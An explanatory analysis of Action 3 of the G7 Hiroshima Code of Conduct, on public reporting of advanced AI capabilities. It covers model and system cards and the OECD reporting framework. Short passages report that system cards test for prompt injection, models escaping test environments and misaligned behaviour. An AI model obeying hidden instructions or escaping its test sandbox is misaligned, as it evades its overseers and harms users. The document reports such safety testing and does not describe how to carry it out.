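# Action 3 of the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct: public reports on what advanced AI systems can and cannot do

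## What does Action 3 ask developers to publish?

Action 3 is one of eleven actions in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code), a voluntary document that the Group of Seven (G7) published on 30 October 2023. Under Action 3, organisations that build advanced AI systems should tell the public what each system can do, where it falls short, and which uses it is and is not suited to. They should do this mainly through transparency reports, each covering one significant new release.

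People outside a developer have few ways to learn these things beyond what the developer chooses to publish. A bank that builds a loan assistant on another company's model, or a school that buys a tutoring program, cannot inspect how the developer trained the model and rarely has the staff to run its own safety tests.

### Where the Code came from

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its work. At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Their instruction, reprinted in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023), listed "promotion of transparency" among the possible topics. Ministers issued an outline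 of principles on 7 September, a fuller draft went out for consultation in October, and the leaders had a finished text by the end of that month.

The G7's Guiding Principles set out eleven aims in general terms, and the Code of Conduct repeats them with more detailed instructions for developers. The actions include testing for risks (Action 1), sharing information about incidents (Action 4), watermarking (Action 7), and protecting personal data and intellectual property (Action 11). Action 3 covers public reports on the systems themselves. Action 5 also involves disclosure, but of a company's risk policies.

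The Code's preamble describes it as "voluntary guidance" to use until governments write something more lasting. The G7 leaders called on developers to commit to it in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), and the European Commission, in *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), presented it as a complement to the binding rules of the EU AI Act, then under negotiation. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, point out that companies may still follow such voluntary texts in anticipation of regulation or refer to them in private contracts, and that courts may take them into account when deciding liability.

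The Code is for organisations "developing the most advanced AI systems", which may be universities or public bodies as well as companies. These systems include the most advanced foundation models, meaning large models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The Code sets no threshold of computing power or test performance. SIIA (2023), a trade association for software and information companies, complained that the October draft left "advanced AI systems" undefined. The final version says "most advanced", which narrows the scope a little. Ten days after it was published, BSA, another software association, was still asking for a definition, and its *Comments on the Group of Seven Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles* (2023) urged the G7 to cover only the most capable models that pose a high risk of harm. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the loose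 wording probably reflects a wish to keep up with the technology.

### The text, clause by clause

The headline duty is to "publicly report advanced AI systems' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The stated purpose is transparency and, through it, accountability. (The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023) gave only transparency as the purpose.)

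Developers should meet the duty partly by publishing transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases". The reports should therefore cover each significant new release. A company that publishes only a general statement of its approach to safety each year has not done this, however good the statement is.

Developers should also keep the reports up to date, along with the instructions for use and the relevant technical documentation. The October draft did not include this duty. The drafters seem to have added it in a hurry, since the published sentence contains the garbled qualifier "as appropriate as".

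Action 3 then lists four kinds of content, which were also absent from the draft. The first is details of the evaluations that the developer ran for risks to safety, security, society and human rights. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Action 1 gives a good idea of the tests the G7 had in mind, because it names the risks that developers should look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation. Developers are meant to run and document those tests under Action 1 and report on them publicly under Action 3.

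The report should also describe the system's capacities and any significant performance limitations that affect where people can properly use it. For example, a hospital in Cardiff needs to know before buying a speech model if it transcribes English well but Welsh badly.

Action 3 also asks for a "discussion and assessment" of the system's effects and risks, naming bias, discrimination, privacy, personal data and fairness as examples. This overlaps with the evaluations but calls for judgement as well as measurement. For example, a developer would report a bias test score with the evaluations, then discuss here what that score means for people who apply for loans.

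The last item is any red-teaming results that bear on whether the system was fit to leave development. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm.

The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence*, was sceptical of much of the Code and dismissed parts of it as political aspiration, but he counted this list among the sections that provide most of its value.

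The last part of Action 3 says the report should be clear enough for deployers and users to interpret the system's output, and for users to use the system appropriately. In BSA's example, a software company that produces an AI system is its developer, and a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans is a deployer. Deployers and users need rather different documents, since the bank's risk officer may want error rates by customer group while someone chatting with the system wants a paragraph of plain warnings. The G7 allows for this with the words "as appropriate and relevant" but does not explain how the documents should differ.

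Some respondents wanted a stricter requirement. *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, which Tim Davies wrote for the civil-society group Connected by Data, proposed that developers verify that users have understood a system's capabilities and limits, and be able to prove it before any liability for misuse passes to those users. The G7 kept the weaker duty to write clearly, without requiring developers to check that users understood.

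### What the wording leaves open

Action 3 does not define "significant", the word that matters most. A release might be significant because the model is much more capable than the one before, because it carries a new kind of risk, because millions of people will use it, or because it has a new name. A release often meets one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a model can become riskier when it gets access to a web browser and a bank account, even if its general ability has not improved.

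The four contents are there "for example". A developer that leaves out its red-teaming results has not plainly departed from the text, although a report with none of the four would hardly contain "meaningful information". (That phrase has no definition either.)

Action 3 sets no deadline, so a developer can comply by publishing a report six months after the release, when most deployers have already made their decisions. It also sets no format, so two developers can both comply and leave a reader unable to compare their systems. It assigns nobody to check whether a report exists or is accurate. The G7 did promise in the preamble to develop monitoring tools, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) later built the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire in which organisations describe their own practices.

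The headline of Action 3 asks developers to report inappropriate uses, but the list of what the reports should contain mentions only "domains of appropriate use". A developer could therefore cover all four items on the list without naming anything people should not do with the system. A company's staff are likely to treat the list as their checklist, so they could easily forget to report inappropriate uses.

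Action 3 doesn't say whether developers may withhold information to protect commercial secrets. Action 4, on sharing information about risks and incidents, ends with the sentence "Such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights," but Action 3 has no equivalent. The October draft of principle 4 also lacked this sentence, and SIIA had asked for that principle to take account of trade secrets and intellectual property. The timing suggests that SIIA's request led to the addition, but doesn't prove it. A developer could argue that Action 4 also mentions reporting to the public, so its protection should extend to all public reports, but "such reporting" more naturally refers only to the reporting described in Action 4. In practice the conflict may be limited, because the four items Action 3 lists for these reports do not include training data, which is what BSA most wanted to keep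 out of principle 3.

The G7 qualifies all of this in the preamble, where it asks organisations to follow the actions in a way "commensurate to the risks". Sanchez-Graells objects that the G7 gives no method for assessing risks or sorting them into tiers. Developers assess the risks themselves, and one that rates its system as low-risk can cite this wording to justify a report with little detail.

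### The White House text behind Action 3

Much of this wording is older than the Hiroshima documents. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September. The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to report publicly "model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Less than seven weeks after the July announcement, almost the same phrase appeared third in the list of possible principles in the G7 Digital & Tech Ministers' Statement (2023).

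Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, told senators in November 2023 that the Code "draws heavily from the voluntary commitments", according to the transcript in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI, one of the seven companies that made those commitments in July, welcomed the Code for extending them beyond the United States. The four items in Action 3 also follow the order of the American list.

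| | White House, commitment 6 | G7, Action 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A pledge by named companies | A call to any developer of the most advanced systems |
| Systems covered | Generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier | "Advanced AI systems", with no threshold |
| What calls for a report | A new significant *public* release | A new significant release |
| Standing of the contents | Reports "should include" them | Reports should include them "for example" |
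| Evaluations | Safety evaluations; dangerous-capability findings only where disclosure is responsible | Safety, security, societal and human rights risks; no stated exception |
| Performance | Significant limitations | Capacities and significant limitations |
| Effects on society | Societal risks such as fairness and bias | Also safety, discrimination, privacy and personal data |
| Hostile testing | Results of adversarial testing | Results of red-teaming |
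| Upkeep | No provision | Keep reports and documentation up to date |

The G7's additions mostly widen the passage's subject matter to include human rights and privacy. The G7 also added a duty to keep the published information up to date. It removed some text too, and those deletions are more interesting.

The American commitments covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of what a new model had to beat. A company that released a model just behind the leaders did not have to publish a report under commitment 6, even if the model was cheap, popular and easy to misuse. SIIA asked the G7 to adopt the same limit, arguing that it would be clear and would spare less risky technology. Without that limit, Action 3 can also apply to developers behind the leaders, but a developer in the middle of the field cannot tell from the text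 whether it is in scope.

Action 3 also drops the White House text's exception for sensitive findings. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. Under the White House text, the company could withhold the details on the ground that publishing them would be irresponsible. Action 3 calls for the details of safety evaluations in the report and includes no such exception. The G7 probably didn't want public reports to contain instructions for misuse. A developer could still justify leaving the details out by citing the phrases "for example" or "commensurate to the risks", and Action 4 gives it a less public channel for sharing information about dangerous capabilities with authorities and other developers. But those phrases would excuse omitting an embarrassing finding just as well as a hazardous one. The White House text is tighter on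 this point because its exception applies only when publication would be irresponsible.

The missing word "public" could also matter. On an ordinary reading, a model that goes only to a handful of business customers has still been released, though not publicly, so Action 3 would apply to it. It is harder to say whether a model that a company uses only in-house has been released at all.

### A small update, read two ways

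Suppose a developer launches a chatbot model in March with a full transparency report, then replaces it in June with an updated version. The new version has the same design but has been trained a little further, is a few points better at programming, and has a decimal added to its name. Does Action 3 call for a new report?

On a strict reading, which emphasizes the word "all", the developer must publish a report, though it can be short. The June version is new and behaves differently from the one the developer tested in March, so the March results describe a model that customers no longer use. Even a change of a few points on a programming test could matter, because programming skill feeds into hacking skill, which Action 1 lists as a risk to test for. The developer cannot know that the change is insignificant until it runs the evaluations again, and by then it will have most of the material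 for a report.

On a lenient reading, a minor update to an existing model does not require a new report because it is not "significant". The word must exclude something, and it is hard to see what it would exclude if not minor updates. The G7 also wants effort in proportion to risk, and a report on every minor update would give readers many near-identical documents.

The duty to keep reports up to date narrows the gap between the two readings. Even under the lenient reading, the developer has to check whether the March report is still accurate, and should amend it if the programming scores or safety results have changed. One report per major model, with a dated note for each update, might be the sensible outcome. But the sentence that sets out this duty also contains the garbled "as appropriate", which a developer that prefers to do nothing can cite as a justification. The developer that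 would have to write the report also chooses which reading to follow.

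## How far do model cards and system cards meet Action 3?

Developers were already publishing model cards and system cards when the G7 wrote Action 3, and they still use them to tell the public about new models, though Action 3 mentions neither. A model card is a short, structured document giving a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer, usually comes out at release, and also covers safety tests and safeguards. Current system cards contain a great deal of what the G7 asks for in Action 3 on dangerous abilities and red-teaming, but much less on which tasks a system is and is not suited to.

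### From model card to system card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors, most of them at Google, proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a one- to two-page record called a model card. The proposal was partly a response to a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs almost never misjudged light-skinned men but misjudged dark-skinned women up to about a third of the time, a difference that a single overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

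Mitchell's card has nine sections, and Action 3 has a counterpart for most of them.

| Section of a 2019 model card | What the developer states | Nearest wording in Action 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, which version | None, apart from the duty to keep reports up to date |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; out-of-scope uses | "Domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" |
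| Factors | Groups of people and conditions that may change performance | None |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why | "Details of the evaluations", for risks only |
| Evaluation data | Which datasets the tests used | "Details of the evaluations", for risks only |
| Training data | What the model learned from | None |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group, and for combinations of groups | "Capacities" and "significant limitations", with no breakdown |
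| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, mitigations | "Discussion and assessment" of effects and risks |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | "Significant limitations" |

The 2019 model card format is stricter than Action 3 in some respects. It has a separate entry for out-of-scope uses, which Action 3's list of contents lacks. It also requires developers to publish results separately for each group, while a general discussion of bias can satisfy Action 3. But the format has no section for red-teaming or for tests of whether a model could help with weapons or hacking, and it does not mention human rights by name.

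Those omissions made sense in 2019. The paper's worked examples were single-purpose programs, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores online comments for toxicity. A large language model can write code, answer medical questions and draft legal letters, so no developer can list all its uses, let alone measure error rates for every group of people in each use. People can also deliberately use it to cause harm.

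The longer format was developed to address this. Meta used the term "system card" in 2022 for explanations of how Instagram ranks posts. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, after more than fifty outside experts had helped it test the model for dangerous behaviour. The word "system" is used because a product's behaviour also depends on the filters and rules around the model. Anthropic called its documents model cards until early 2025, and people still use the two terms interchangeably. For example, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, uses "model card" for an Anthropic document of more than 200 pages.

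### Twelve indicators out of a hundred

A card can match the wording of Action 3 and still leave out a lot, because the Code asks for only part of what a developer could disclose. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, measured how large that part is. They took 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information about a foundation model, and marked which of them six government policies called for. The Code called for 12. (They read the whole Code, so some of the 12 may come from actions other than Action 3.)

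Seven of the 12 concern the model itself, a category that includes descriptions and tests of its capabilities, limitations, risks and safeguards. The other five are "downstream", which covers what happens after release, such as what the usage policy forbids, how the developer enforces it, how many people use the model, and what guidance other companies get for building on it responsibly. None is "upstream", which covers the data, labour, computing power and code that go into a model.

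A developer can therefore follow the Code without telling anyone which books and websites it used for training, how much computing power it used, or how it treated the people who labelled its data. Actions 1 and 11 also cover training data, but neither calls for a public description of what the model learned from. Under Action 1, developers should make their datasets traceable to support testing. Action 11 calls for them to manage data quality and mentions "transparency" as one possible measure to keep systems from divulging confidential data.

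Developers have used this freedom. OpenAI's December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which introduced GPT-5.2, described the model's training data in one sentence, as material from the public internet, partners, users, trainers and researchers. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists as undisclosed the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

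Because Action 3 is about what a system can do, information about training data seems more relevant to it than information about computing power. A hospital choosing a speech model needs its error rate in Welsh far more than a count of the chips that trained it. But people need to know about the training data to interpret test results. If the questions in a test were also in the training data, a high score partly reflects memory, and someone who reads only the score cannot tell how much.

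The Code matched the third-highest number of indicators among the six policies. The EU AI Act matched 30, a transparency bill then before the US Congress 20, Canada's voluntary code 9, the White House commitments 7 and President Biden's executive order on AI 5. The G7 thus asked for more than the White House commitments it borrowed from, and nearly all of the increase was in downstream indicators, which rose from one to five.

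The totals are a rough guide, since they give a description of the model's risks the same weight as the amount of water used to cool the data centre. Bommasani and colleagues' more serious complaint was that the policies lack precision. A developer might state that a model sometimes invents references, show an example, or measure how often this happens. The 100 indicators distinguish between these levels of evidence, but the policies mostly call only for the description.

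Even a benchmark score can mislead readers who don't know how the test was run. When Google compared its Gemini model with GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, it gave Gemini 32 worked examples and let it reason step by step, while the GPT-4 score came from 5 examples and ordinary prompting. Bommasani and colleagues argue that this difference in method obscured the comparison. Action 3 asks for "details" only of evaluations for risk, so a developer that published both MMLU scores without disclosing the difference would arguably have complied.

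### Claude Fable 5.2, item by item

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's current leading model on 9 November. Both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

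The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regularly reviews model cards and system cards. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the system card, citing section numbers and quoting long passages, but passes quickly over whatever had not changed since earlier cards. Some of the information called for in Action 3 is in other documents. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* is a guide for software developers, its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length about the dangers of its models, and its Usage Policy sets rules for customers.

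| Item in Action 3 | In the system card | In other documents | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Detailed results on biology, cybersecurity and AI research | Launch page: achievements in coding, science and engineering | The launch page is also an advertisement |
| Limitations | Poor judgement of novelty; tests of honesty and of impossible tasks | Prompting guide: everyday faults in long tasks | A reader has to combine the two documents |
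| Appropriate uses | Fable for general use, Mythos for approved users | Launch page: hard technical work; application routes for Mythos | Very broad domains |
| Inappropriate uses | Safeguards that block certain dangerous tasks | Usage Policy: forbidden uses | A permitted use may still be unsuitable |
| Risk evaluations | Biology, cybersecurity, autonomy, misaligned behaviour | Risk Report: the longer argument | No clear score at which the next biology threshold applies |
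| Human rights | Tests on malicious influence campaigns | None identified | No heading for human rights in Mowshowitz's outline |
| Bias and discrimination | A chapter on safeguards and harmlessness | None identified | No heading for bias against groups in Mowshowitz's outline |
| Privacy | No heading in Mowshowitz's outline | Launch page: a section on data privacy | Handling customers' data differs from what the model reveals about people |
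| Red-teaming | Hidden-instruction attacks, escapes from test environments, outside testing | None needed | Few readers can judge the results |
| Clarity for users | Long and technical | Prompting guide, for software developers | Little for ordinary users |

The risk evaluations are the strongest part. In one exercise, participants used the model on two research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people on the first problem and 14 of the 16 on the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at literature review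 and computational analysis but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty".

This meets the request for "details of the evaluations", and it gives outsiders the reasoning they need to dispute the company's decisions. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached its second biology threshold, but complained that nobody could tell what result would have crossed it. He rejected its decision on a different threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, partly because the evaluator METR had just estimated that such research was going about 1.9 times faster inside Anthropic.

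The same exercise shows why limitations and uses are harder. A university could reasonably conclude that it should let the model search the literature but not rank grant applications by originality. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes give the finding, but the university has to work out the unsuitable use for itself. The Usage Policy doesn't fill this gap, because it lists the uses that Anthropic forbids. Ranking grant applications isn't an abuse, but it may be unsuitable because the model may do it badly.

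The most practical account of the model's faults may be in the prompting guide. Anthropic arranged the guide by symptom, so a programmer can look up what to do when the model stops before finishing the work, or when a coding agent repeats existing code instead of merging it. This is the "instruction for use" that Action 3 mentions alongside transparency reports. A manager deciding whether to buy the system would also benefit from the guide, but is unlikely to look under "prompt engineering" for it.

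Human rights, bias and privacy get the least visible treatment. The section on influence campaigns covers part of this, since Action 1 lists disinformation among the threats to democratic values and human rights. Mowshowitz skips familiar material, so the card may contain more on bias than his outline suggests. Still, there is no obvious place to check whether the company assessed the model's effects on rights such as freedom of expression or a fair trial.

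OpenAI's cards raise the same difficulty. In the contents list of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the first nine chapters have headings for health, hallucinations and users under 18, but none for bias, privacy or human rights. OpenAI could be testing for discriminatory answers under a broader heading such as "Safe Completions". Bommasani and colleagues suggested that developers keep a field for every item, mark it as undisclosed when they disclose nothing, and explain why if possible. Readers would then at least know whether they had missed something.

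Both companies report red-teaming much more fully, going well beyond the brief mention of results that would satisfy Action 3. The Fable 5.2 card covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read, and escapes by models from the closed environments where Anthropic tests them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did some of the testing. The GPT-6 Astra card has chapters on similar attacks and includes outside evaluations by the same institute and by Apollo Research.

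Neither company discloses much about what goes into building its models. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change from previous cards in the Fable 5.2 card's section on training. Action 3 does not ask for such a section, so the limited disclosure does not count against Anthropic under the Code.

Anthropic also keeps its cards current, as Action 3 requires. It published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and added a dated list of corrections two days later. Most were small, such as wrong model names on charts, but one corrected which setting gave the model its best result on a business simulation, and another concerned a description of safeguards that the company had since changed. Anthropic then issued new cards for versions 5.1 and 5.2, in line with the strict reading of "all new significant releases". OpenAI did less for GPT-5.2 in 2025, publishing an update to the GPT-5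 card that referred readers to the earlier documents for the safety measures that had stayed largely the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is a full card with a change log.

### One document for experts and everyone else

System cards do badly on Action 3's demand for clarity, largely because they cover testing so thoroughly. The Fable 5 card ran to 319 pages, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong, admits that its writer skipped parts of the card. The review of the Fable 5.1 card assumes some familiarity with system cards and advises confused readers to ask an AI model. Fable is among its suggestions, and a newcomer who chooses it depends on the system under review to explain its own faults.

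How a card divides its pages matters as well as its length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card devotes about fifty pages to whether the model follows its developers' intentions and whether people can monitor its reasoning, but only about one page to hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. Safety researchers may well think that balance is right, but someone who uses the model to check a tenancy agreement needs something close to the reverse.

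In *Building trust in AI*, an OECD article about the company's approach to transparency, Anthropic argued that standard model cards are technically comprehensive but "often fail to communicate key information to non-specialists". It based this on developing its own materials and talking to various groups of readers, and offered no measurements. It responded with a simplified "model report" of essential facts and test results, published on its Transparency Hub, a website for information on its models and policies. Anthropic says the model report also makes its models easier to compare.

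A summary of a page or two, with the same headings for each model, in a way brings back the short card that Mitchell and her colleagues proposed. A school can read it before buying a tutoring program, and readers can see what has changed from one model to the next. The summary may also be the only part most people read, so it could do more to meet Action 3's clarity requirement than another hundred pages of results.

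But the developer's employees decide which facts are essential. Their summary of the biology exercise, for example, could be accurate and still give readers too favorable a picture. They could report that Mythos 5.2 is highly capable of supporting literature review and did not reach the second biology threshold, but leave out the model's poor sense of what is new, which a research manager needs to know about, and the rise from 8.4 to 15 days, which is a reason to watch the next model closely.

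Short summaries also convey exceptions poorly. A summary might call a model "suitable for customer service", but a bank needs to know which languages and kinds of complaint the model fails on. Deployers need more detail than the public does, but seldom have the staff to read 300 pages. A mid-length document written for them, organised by use and linked to the underlying tests, would fit the wording of Action 3 better than either the full card or the summary. The prompting guide comes closest to this, but it helps people who have already chosen the model.

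## How do companies report on Action 3, and which have done so?

System cards and their summaries each cover one system or a small family of systems. The OECD's reporting framework instead collects documents in which an organisation describes its general practices, including whether it publishes system cards. People call both kinds of document transparency reports, so they are easy to confuse. In Action 3 the term means a public document about one significant new release, but the OECD also uses it in the titles of the submissions it receives, such as OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

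A hospital that wants to know a speech model's error rate in Welsh won't find it in an OECD submission. At best, it will learn where the developer publishes error rates. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of Amazon's submission as 23 pages, which cover the practices of the whole company, whereas a system card can spend hundreds of pages on one model.

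An organisation can also publish a thorough card with every release and never send the OECD anything, or fill in the questionnaire every year and publish no cards.

### How the OECD framework came about

The Code included no way to find out who was following it. In 2024, under Italy's G7 presidency, the group's Digital and Tech Working Group asked the OECD to develop one. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with G7 governments and experts from business, universities and civil society, then tested it from 9 July to 6 September. According to the Italian presidency's summary, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations took part, from five G7 countries and five others. They included developers of advanced AI, research institutions, and firms that sell AI auditing and compliance services.

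The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* gave 15 April as the date for the first submissions and named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that helped develop the framework. The OECD announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency* that nineteen organisations took part in the first round.

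The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, most of them open-ended. The OECD estimated in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that an organisation would need three to four hours to answer them. That is enough time to describe what a company already does, but not to evaluate a new model.

Action 3 fell under question 3a of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. Organisations had to say whether they publish "clear and understandable" reports or technical documentation on the capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses of their advanced AI systems. Three sub-questions followed:

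- How often does the organisation usually update these reports?
- How do the reports reflect new significant releases?
- Which of the contents named in Action 3, such as evaluations of risks to human rights and the results of red-teaming, does it make public?

The OECD took the list in the last sub-question almost word for word from the Code, so an organisation that went through it item by item would have roughly checked its own compliance.

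### What the OECD checks

According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an organisation answers every question and attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has left no question blank, and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true or whether the practices described are good. The OECD publishes the submission in full and may also ask for supporting information, which it keeps private.

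Organisations must complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months. Those that do so and commit to the Code can appear, with their logos, on the OECD's website under the "HAIP (Hiroshima AI Process) Brand". The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

The OECD can remove an organisation from the brand page if it turns out not to be in an eligible jurisdiction, goes more than a year without a new submission, misses the deadline for extra information the OECD has requested, or has given inaccurate information or acted out of line with its submission. The OECD can establish the first three grounds from its own files. The fourth is much harder to apply, because OECD staff do not look for false answers and the rules don't say who else should. In practice, a researcher, journalist or employee would probably have to find the discrepancy and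 press the OECD to act.

Outsiders can check a company's answers about Action 3 more easily than its answers about most other actions. If a company tells the OECD that it publishes a model card with each model and then releases a model without one, anyone can notice. Outsiders have far less chance of checking other answers, such as how the company screens its staff for insider threats.

### Three companies' answers to question 3a

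OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all filed on 15 April 2025 and said they publish the kind of documentation Action 3 describes, but they differed on which releases require it.

OpenAI wrote that it "typically" issues system cards for significant new releases that advance the frontier of capabilities or bring new risks. This amounts to a fairly narrow definition of "significant", which the G7 left undefined. A cheap model that was less capable than the company's best and posed no new risks could go without a card even if a hundred million people used it. The White House commitments had a similar limit, which the G7 dropped.

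OpenAI's test is somewhat broader because it includes new risks. The 12 cards and addenda in its submission include one for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and one for adding image generation to GPT-4o. Both releases let people do new things with the technology, whether or not the underlying model was smarter.

OpenAI gave less detail about what its cards contain. It told the OECD that they cover capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations, societal risks, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, but it didn't go through the list in the last sub-question. In its answer to 3a, it didn't mention evaluations of risks to human rights or how often it updates published cards. It said it discloses training data sources only "at a high level" because of trade secrets.

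Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a much shorter answer but makes a much broader commitment. In it, the company said that it publishes a card or an addendum "with each model release", so there is no need to judge which releases are significant. Anthropic repeated this in 2026 in its first Risk Report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for managing catastrophic risks), writing that it publishes system cards each time it releases a model.

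Anthropic told the OECD in a single sentence that all of the listed information was public. That is a strong claim, since the list includes evaluations of risks to human rights. The company gave no page numbers, and the only card it linked to in that answer, through its Transparency Hub, was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To confirm the claim, a reader would have to search the documents for each item, and the OECD's staff did not have to do this before publishing the answer.

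Most of Anthropic's other answers point to a section of the Transparency Hub. This gives the company only one set of pages to keep current, but those pages change, so the submission no longer records what Anthropic was telling people in April 2025. Many of the answers link to the hub's *Voluntary Commitments* page, which by July 2026 described how the company complied with SB 53, a California law that took effect nine months after the submission. Readers would need an archived copy to compare one year's practices with the next.

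Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes several layers of documents, which reflect the company's different roles:

- For models that it trains and deploys itself, such as Phi-4, it provides model cards and updates them for new models and "significant updates".
- For platform services, through which customers build on models, it publishes Transparency Notes. It had issued 40 since 2019, all on a template that covers capabilities, limitations and intended uses.
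- For applications such as its Copilot assistants, it publishes answers to frequently asked questions, written for people who are unlikely to look for documentation.

Microsoft also publishes a yearly report on its whole responsible AI programme. The product-level documents are more useful for Action 3 because some are written for deployers and others for ordinary users. As an example of how it updates them, Microsoft cited its note on the Azure OpenAI Service, which it first published in 2022 and revised in May 2024 to cover GPT-4o. But it didn't say which of the items in Action 3 it makes public, so it's unclear whether, for instance, it publishes red-teaming results for all its models.

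Elsewhere in the submission, Microsoft defines "unsupported uses" as foreseeable uses that it did not design or evaluate a system for, or that it advises customers to avoid. This is close to what "inappropriate use" ought to mean. But Microsoft says its teams consider these uses in internal impact assessments, and does not say that it publishes the results.

Not all the notes are public. Microsoft's Smart Impression feature drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. Microsoft gives its note on the feature's capabilities, limits and intended uses to customers and to prospective customers who ask. A hospital can therefore read the note before buying the feature, but a patient whose scan the software helped to summarise may not be able to.

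Going by what they told the OECD, the three companies would respond differently to a small update that brings no new kind of risk. Anthropic would publish a card or an addendum, Microsoft would update its documents if it considered the change significant, and OpenAI would probably not issue a new card. All three could still answer "yes" to the main question.

### Version 2.0

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris, around the time of a G7 digital ministers' meeting. OECD (2026) described it as simpler and better suited to small and medium-sized companies. Some of the companies that answer the questionnaire also helped write it. Microsoft worked in the informal OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia.

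Respondents to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* now tick one or more roles. Model developers build and train models, application developers turn models into products or services, and deployers put those products to use. The OECD recommends each question to some or all of these groups. Action 3 mainly falls under question 15 and its two follow-ups, and question 16 overlaps with it.

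| Question | Recommended for | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| 15. Does the organisation publish reports or documentation on capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses? Can non-technical readers understand them? | All three roles | Yes; no; not applicable |
| 15.A. What does the public documentation for *any* of its AI products include? | All three roles, after a "yes" | Any of: risk management policies; summary of evaluation results; summary of red-teaming and other test results; capabilities, behaviours and limitations, including domains of use or risk thresholds; technical documentation and instructions; monitoring of interactions between AI agents; plain-language summaries; other. Links to follow |
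| 15.B. How often does it usually update the reports? | All three roles, after a "yes" | One of: at or before major product releases; at set intervals; other |
| 16. How does it share the results of risk evaluations with outside groups? | Model and application developers | Any of: public documents; protected sharing; reports to regulators; direct work with safety institutes, civil society or academics; other; not applicable. A written description follows |

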